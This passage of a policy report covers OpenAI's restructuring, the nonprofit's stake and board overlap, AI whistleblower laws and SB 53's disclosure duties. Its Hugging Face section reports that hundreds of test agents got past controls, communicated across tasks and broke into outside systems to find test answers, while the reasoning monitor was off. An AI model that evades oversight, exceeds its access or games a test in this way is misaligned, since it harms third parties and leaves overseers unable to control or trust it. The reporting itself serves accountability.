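| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the 20 concessions |
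| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, by rumour | 26%, plus a warrant |

The attorneys general did not restore the nonprofit's right to decide what happens to AGI. Microsoft's licence now covers AGI, so OpenAI can no longer keep it off the market.

### What the nonprofit's stake is worth

In January 2025 the press reported that the nonprofit might get a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. Investors had valued the company at $157 billion the previous October, and it was raising more money at a reported $340 billion. The stake would have been about 19% of the company at the lower valuation and about 9% at the higher one.

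The nonprofit received 26% of a company worth $500 billion, a stake worth $130 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's growth, since a 9–19% stake would have been worth about $45–95 billion at that valuation. The remaining $35–85 billion came from the larger stake.

The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then, although its stake has gained value. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% of the company, and was worth about $190 billion (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

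In return the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above investors' caps, which is much harder to price. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the caps add up to $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of profits below them. If OpenAI earned exactly $1 trillion over its lifetime, the old terms would give the nonprofit $20 billion and a 26% share would give it $260 billion. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the old terms would give it $4.02 trillion and the 26% share $1.3 trillion. The two come out equal when profits reach about $1.32 trillion. (This ignores the warrant, later share issues and the timing of the payments.)

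So the new terms are better for the charity if OpenAI does fairly well, and far worse if it comes to dominate the economy. In the $5 trillion example, an extra $2.7 trillion would go to private shareholders, who already own most of the leading AI company.

OpenAI says that the nonprofit's stake and warrant position it to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". That could be true even if the exchange was unfair. Not For Private Gain said it could not judge the exchange's fairness because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the size of the warrant.

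The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a $500 billion valuation, and ignoring new share issues, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. The share price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6% a year over the 15 years.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. If the warrant were for 5% of the company (again an invented figure), it would be worth $250 billion at the threshold, more than the Foundation's entire stake today. After 14 years, with the share price at nine times its starting level, the Safety and Security Committee might have to decide whether to hold back a powerful new model. Its members would know that a long delay could cost the charity $250 billion. An ordinary shareholding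 also loses value when a company slows down, but the loss is gradual and the shares don't expire.

The warrant probably has little effect for now. The committee's members are allowed to consider only the mission, and a delay of a few weeks hardly matters over 15 years. The warrant would have more influence on a very large decision, such as whether to stop competing and help a safer rival. Directors could then tell themselves that more money for the charity also serves the mission.

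The public gets nothing from the Foundation's shares in OpenAI until the Foundation spends the money. OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience (protection against the risks AI creates) but did not say when it would pay. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. This is about 0.5% of $190 billion, whereas American law would require a private foundation of that size to pay out about 5% a year, or $9.5 billion. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than the assets in a normal endowment, which justifies some of the delay. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and if the Foundation believes this, it has little reason to save its money for later.

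### The committee and the two boards

The best evidence that the committee has real power is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026 he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other requests for information had also ended up delaying a model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

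Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The committee is older than the restructuring, so some of the delays may be too. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or just waited for late test results. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked OpenAI to give up much.

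A part-time committee needs staff to monitor a company with thousands of employees. By September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to oversee the PBC. It made its first full-time hires in March, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with agreements that gave the nonprofit final authority over safety.

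The PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors can require the PBC to supply more. But nearly all of those directors also sit on the PBC's board.

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, joined both boards in July. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreements require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but let the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

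On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. His appointment met a requirement that a second director serve only the nonprofit within a year. California's agreement refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC, but even OpenAI's critics have accepted Christiano as meeting the requirement. He brings expertise that the nonprofit badly needed. But nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, so when the Foundation votes on whether to remove a PBC director, most of those voting are judging themselves or a fellow PBC director.

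Not For Private Gain concluded from this overlap that if most directors are loyal to the PBC first, the Foundation's power over appointments mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. An arrangement that looks like public control can then work like the special shares that technology founders use to keep their jobs.

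The harshest assessment of the first year is the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website from autumn 2026. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly published it, because the site quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its publisher's own, and the quotation nearly matches the summary of a letter that EyesOnOpenAI (2026) sent him that month. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for board governance but not their intent. This seems fair, although the site also describes Christiano's appointment as "last minute" when he was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline.

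The verdict on safety is less careful. According to the headline, OpenAI has "dismantled safety teams" since the restructuring, but the details below it describe four teams that OpenAI closed over roughly two years, and much of that period came before the agreements.

The coalition has a stronger case on conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Altman has more than $2 billion in around nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The agreements call for "robust" policies on conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has not published the details of its policy.

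### The Hugging Face incident

Over roughly two and a half days in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face said the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

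OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not see why it mattered. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police.

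The agreements had made the mission the only consideration in decisions like this one, so Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The rule may not have been broken, because it binds directors and committee members, and employees seem to have made the decisions in May, June and July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of those employees told the committee.

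The agreements are most explicit about the committee's right to halt a release, but the models in this incident were still in testing when they did the damage. The committee also has authority over "model development", so it could have demanded better containment or closer supervision, but only if it had known about the problem. Its directors are part-time and have no staff of their own, so they depend on the company to tell them.

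In an account published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got past its controls and had also compromised parts of its own research systems. It said the incident had not affected customer data or its products, and that it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring. The Safety and Security Committee was to oversee the investigation. OpenAI also paused some of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, until it could meet a higher security standard.

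Anthropic and Meta disclosed the same summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. So OpenAI's unusual structure did not cause the problem, and an ordinary company might have done no better. But Bonta and Jennings had accepted the restructuring partly because they expected the nonprofit to make OpenAI more careful than an ordinary company. Not For Private Gain thought OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious of the three.

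### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May a jury rejected his $150 billion claim, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk lost because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed the charity or vindicate the restructuring, which Bonta and Jennings had approved separately.

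The trial was more useful as a source of evidence. Besides the testimony of Kolter and Taylor, it produced text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives. EyesOnOpenAI said these raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. On 6 May, before the verdict, the coalition wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the agreement and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Bonta had promised not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts, so he would have grounds to reopen the deal if the trial evidence proved that it had left some out. The letter raised that possibility but did not prove it.

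On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. He had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.

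He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The court has not yet tested any of these allegations.

Bonta's claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. Both apply to businesses in general, so he could have brought much the same case against an AI company that had never been a charity. The suit is good evidence that a state can act against a frontier developer, but it provides little evidence about whether the restructuring agreements gave Bonta any extra power.

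It may even be evidence that the agreements have not worked. The quarterly meetings were supposed to give Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. But he says he needed subpoenas to learn about the incidents, and that OpenAI responded mainly with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the reporting arrangements failed the first time they were badly needed. OpenAI may have a different account of what it told him and when, and nobody has published what the two sides discussed at their meetings.

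Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and he wants it to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. It could count far more violations, since misleading statements may also qualify, but the court orders are likely to matter more than the penalties to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

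On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Even so, the assessors have the technical staff that the Safety and Security Committee appears to lack. OpenAI invited them, and the restructuring agreements give them no right to stay.

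### The annual report and the stock market listing

The agreements also require the PBC to report publicly on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, what staff and money the committee has, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The agreements only require the report to "demonstrate" progress, which OpenAI could do with a list of achievements.

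OpenAI's next big change will probably be a stock market listing. Its finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listings, to examine Altman's business dealings before any listing, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

A listing would make the distinction between the Foundation's two kinds of stock more important. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the PBC's board through its Class N stock. This benefits the public because the Foundation can sell shares to pay for its charitable work without giving up its say over safety. But by selling, it would also lose the votes that help it protect directors whom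 other shareholders want to remove.

The Foundation can give up its Class N stock too. The California Attorney General's Office left that decision to the Foundation's board, nine of whose eleven members also serve the PBC. Bonta would probably get 21 days' notice, since the Foundation must notify him before it consents to a change of control. He would then have to decide whether to challenge it in court.

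## Whom do AI whistleblower protections cover?

OpenAI employees noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the Safety and Security Committee could act only on what somebody told it. Whistleblower protections give employees in that position a legal remedy if their employer fires, demotes or otherwise punishes them for reporting a problem.

Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes American law as a patchwork. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. For employees of private companies, federal protection usually depends on reporting a particular offence, such as securities fraud. Most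 states also protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York goes further. Few American laws govern how a company trains or tests an AI model, so an engineer may see something reckless and have no violation to report.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Many AI employees had signed contracts that discouraged them from speaking out. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. That September, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that departing staff could not reveal that they had signed such an agreement, the San Francisco Public Press reported. OpenAI backed down after the press covered Kokotajlo's case.

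In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Other whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before giving information to federal authorities, and made workers give up any reward for giving it. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Securities law was useful because an SEC rule forbids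 companies to obstruct people who want to contact the commission, even if the obstruction fails. The rule does much less for somebody who thinks a model is dangerous but has no securities violation to report.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican whose office had obtained the SEC complaint, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays them for work, so it applies far beyond AI companies. A recruiter at a bank could qualify for a report about the bank's hiring software.

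The bill would protect workers who report any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, including violations of discrimination, wage and competition law. Workers could also report security lapses that might let somebody steal a state-of-the-art system. Even if no law is broken, they could report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

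Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. No other federal whistleblower law contains them, and a worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then defend itself with a cosmetic response. This problem is probably smaller than they suggest, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording is a bigger problem for a worker who has just discovered a danger, because a company cannot fail to respond to something it doesn't know about. A court that read the clause literally could leave that worker's first report to a manager unprotected.

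Luskin describes the bill's standard as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is somewhat stricter. An employee who sincerely believes without any evidence that an AI system is dangerous is acting in good faith, but the belief probably isn't reasonable. Employees who have evidence would still be protected if they turned out to be wrong.

The bill would protect a worker who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. It would also protect internal reports to a supervisor or someone else with authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect people who go to the press, so the "Right to Warn" signatories could not have relied on it when they published their letter.

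A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If the worker won, the company would have to reinstate them with the same seniority, pay twice their lost wages with interest, and compensate them for other losses, including legal costs.

It is often hard to prove why a company fired somebody. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The bill would borrow its burden of proof from an aviation law. In a case like hers, the employee would have to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The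 company, which holds most of the documents, would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

The pay formula fits AI companies badly because their employees hold so much of their wealth in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic, whose median pay was about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a court counts only cash as lost wages, an engineer who spent a year out of work would get twice $278,500, which equals one year's normal pay. The doubling would then not punish the company, and the engineer might also have lost shares from earlier years. Courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has not yet fully earned, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity. They also want it to protect foreign workers, who can lose the right to live in the United States when an employer stops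 sponsoring their visas.

No contract could waive the rights in the bill, and a company could not force a worker into private arbitration. For example, OpenAI could not use a nondisclosure agreement against somebody who told Congress about a danger. But the bill does not forbid companies from writing such agreements, and an employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may stay silent. The bill also might not have helped Kokotajlo, because he risked his shares by refusing to sign a promise, which is not a report to a regulator.

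Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. Only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while only a committee had approved the Senate's. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections but would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes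 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### California's narrower law

SB 53's whistleblower chapter took effect in January 2026 and protects far fewer people. Its main rules apply to "covered employees", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court could limit it to part of the safety team.

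A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Child safety concerns like those at OpenAI would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

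SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk before harm occurs, because it defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". For other safety problems, the San Francisco Public Press reported, employees get protection only after the problem has caused injury or death. Its comparison of several laws wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Predicting the size of a disaster is still difficult, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that had supported an early draft of the bill, said an employee would need "a crystal ball".

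Employees outside the covered group can still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 made some safety failures illegal. For example, a large frontier developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to monitor internal tests but fails to, any employee can report that to the government. The general law may protect more people than the clause on catastrophic risk.

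Covered employees can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubts whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI points out that the attorney general may be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law.

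Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. At OpenAI, the directors who receive reports are probably those of the PBC, who do not include the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim if the company worked out who wrote the report.

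SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill in some respects. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not adopt a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A judge can also grant temporary relief early in a case, which could let an employee keep the job while the case continues. But SB 53 does not ban arbitration agreements, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company counts as a large frontier developer only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and the maximum fine is 0.002% of that amount, so a lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent.

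### How contractors lost their protection

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members. An expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the text in early September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

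The change matters because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about bad publicity and their trade secrets. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The Signals Network, which supports tech whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Rosenberg was also disappointed.

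Excluding contractors seems a blunt way to protect trade secrets. SB 53 already keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report on, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These safeguards could have covered contractors' reports too. American aviation, car and rail laws protect contractors who report safety hazards, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and those industries also have trade secrets.

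### Protection in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive covers employees, self-employed workers, volunteers, job applicants and contractors' staff. It also protects relatives, which LawAI thinks would be valuable in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. People can go public and keep their protection if official channels have failed or if the danger to the public is imminent. They can also report to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models and runs what Gitau and colleagues call the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

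The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, while S. 1792 also covers conduct that is dangerous but legal. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which makes dangerous conduct more likely to be a breach in Europe than in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but European law probably could not stop an American employer from firing her for it.

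### An employee and a contractor see an unmonitored test

Suppose a large AI company in San Francisco is testing whether a new model can break into computers. Mara, an engineer who maintains the company's servers, notices that nobody has turned on the monitoring system. She fears the model could escape and attack other businesses. Her manager promises to look into it next month. She writes to the state and federal attorneys general, and the company fires her.

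S. 1792 would protect Mara if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific, and that a month's delay was not an appropriate response. The company would argue that the manager's promise was a response. Her case would be weaker if the company had fired her immediately after she first told her manager, because it would not yet have had time to respond inappropriately.

Under California law, Mara may not be a covered employee, because her job is to run servers. Even if she is, she needs reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. A model that attacked hospitals could cause one, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got into five customer datasets, which is far less than $1 billion in damage. Her best argument would rest on the company's published framework. If it includes a promise to monitor such tests, she can report a violation of SB 53 like any other employee. If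 not, California may give her no protection.

Now suppose the person who notices is Jonas, a contractor the company pays directly. S. 1792 would protect him just as it would protect Mara. California's laws would not, unless he persuaded a court that he was really an employee. LawAI thinks that might be possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract.

Jonas might instead work for an outside organisation that tests the model. S. 1792 would then forbid his own employer from punishing him, but the AI company could still cut off his access. Gitau and colleagues want to close this gap by covering anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement. The staff of the four organisations now examining OpenAI from inside would probably benefit.

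| Who reports the test | S. 1792, if Congress passes it | California law | EU law, for somebody working in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protected if the danger is catastrophic or the company broke the law | Protected if the company breached the AI Act |
| Other employee | Same | Protected if the company broke the law, including by ignoring its framework | Same |
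| Contractor whom the company pays | Same | Not protected | Same |
| Employee of an outside tester | Protected only against the tester | Protected at most against the tester, for reports of lawbreaking | Probably the same |

Each entry also applies only if the person has reasonable grounds for the report and makes it to a recipient listed in the law. If Mara or Jonas went straight to a newspaper, neither American law would protect them.

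### Who signed the coalition letter, and what they hoped to expose

The coalition sent its 2025 letter supporting S. 1792 to the chair of the Senate committee handling the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists all 22 signatories. Several exist to help whistleblowers, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, were concerned about catastrophic risk. The Tech Oversight Project represented anti-monopoly advocates.

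*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) collects statements from the bill's introduction, in which some supporters explained what they hoped insiders would reveal. Gandhi wanted national security concerns to reach regulators "before they spiral into preventable harm". Americans for Responsible Innovation also mentioned public safety and national security. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which promotes whistleblowing about fraud, put protecting investors first.

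In the joint letter, the groups praised engineers who exposed powerful models "released without proper safeguards" and former staff who revealed data on digital harms to young people. The second example matches the concerns of the Center for Humane Technology, the Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign for safer online platforms.

Labour and consumer groups also signed, including the National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA and the National Consumers League. They probably had the most to gain from the clause on violations of federal law. It would protect a warehouse worker who reported that scheduling software was cheating staff out of overtime, or a bank employee who reported that a lending model discriminated illegally. The clause could also help anti-monopoly advocates learn about pricing software that lets competitors fix prices. SB 53's rules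 on catastrophic risk would not cover any of these reports.

All three groups therefore stood to gain from S. 1792, while SB 53 benefited AI safety advocates most. But AI Now, DAIR and the Open Markets Institute did not sign the letter, and neither did two of the best-known AI safety organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

### Do such laws make people speak up?

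Nobody outside the California government knows how often AI employees have used SB 53's protections. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general will publish the first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest. Attorney General Rob Bonta said he needed subpoenas to learn about OpenAI's testing incidents, but he has not said whether an employee first alerted him. The summary may be hard to interpret, since few reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report.

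Other industries provide good evidence that insiders' information is valuable. Luskin cites US Justice Department figures showing that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. These figures don't show that protection from retaliation made people report, because the federal law behind many of those cases also pays whistleblowers a share of the money. People who might receive millions of dollars have a reason to take risks that AI engineers would not have under S. 1792, which offers no reward.

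The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows how the definition of an employee can limit whistleblower protections. The Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

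## What must AI developers disclose, and does disclosure change their conduct?

Whistleblower laws depend on an employee willing to take a risk. A transparency mandate requires the company itself to disclose, whether or not an employee comes forward.

Campaigners have asked AI developers for four main kinds of information. In a safety framework, a company explains in advance how it will test its models for dangers and what it will do if it finds any. A report on a released model, usually called a system card or model card, gives the results of those tests. In an incident report, a company tells a government agency that something has gone wrong. The fourth kind is information about data, labour and affected people, such as whose writing a company used for training, or what data a recommendation to fire somebody was based on.

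AI safety advocates mostly wanted frameworks, model reports and incident reports, because the company building a dangerous model may be the only one that knows about the danger. AI ethics advocates wanted more disclosure about data, labour and affected people. A 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement called for both transparency and action on exploitative labour, and the AI Now Institute has long complained that people often don't know a system has judged them. Economic Security California Action, the anti-monopoly group most involved in California's law, supported safety disclosures but also wanted the same bill to provide public compute.

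California has legislated on all of this in three separate laws. SB 53 covers frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 947 covers disclosure to workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored SB 947 and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. If an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or fire a worker, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

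These laws help different people. A dismissed warehouse worker could use an SB 947 notice to contest the dismissal, but an SB 53 framework about biological weapons would not help that worker. The labour federation supported SB 53 as well.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the successor to a much stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the system. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to find out whether a customer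 meant to train such a model.

Critics of the bill objected to its new liability, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used to make important decisions or handle sensitive data. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to study the problem.

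In a June 2025 report, the experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". They compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and hidden it. AI developers likewise know the most about what their models can do, so the experts wanted policymakers and outside researchers to see their risk assessments.

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. In July 2025 Wiener added disclosure duties based on the experts' report. The bill had three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In the press release announcing the changes (Encode AI, 2025), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the bill would also open up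 computing power that only "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" had. The sponsors formed a coalition because they worked on the same bill despite their different priorities.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed dozens of other supporters, including AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, several unions, Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California and the children's group Common Sense Media. AI Now, DAIR and the Open Markets Institute were again missing. Anthropic was the only leading AI company on the list. It argued that most of its rivals already published safety policies, but competition might tempt them to cut back unless the law required everyone to continue.

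### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

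SB 53 requires a company to describe its own thresholds and precautions, but does not set a minimum level of safety for models. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but not for having weak ones.

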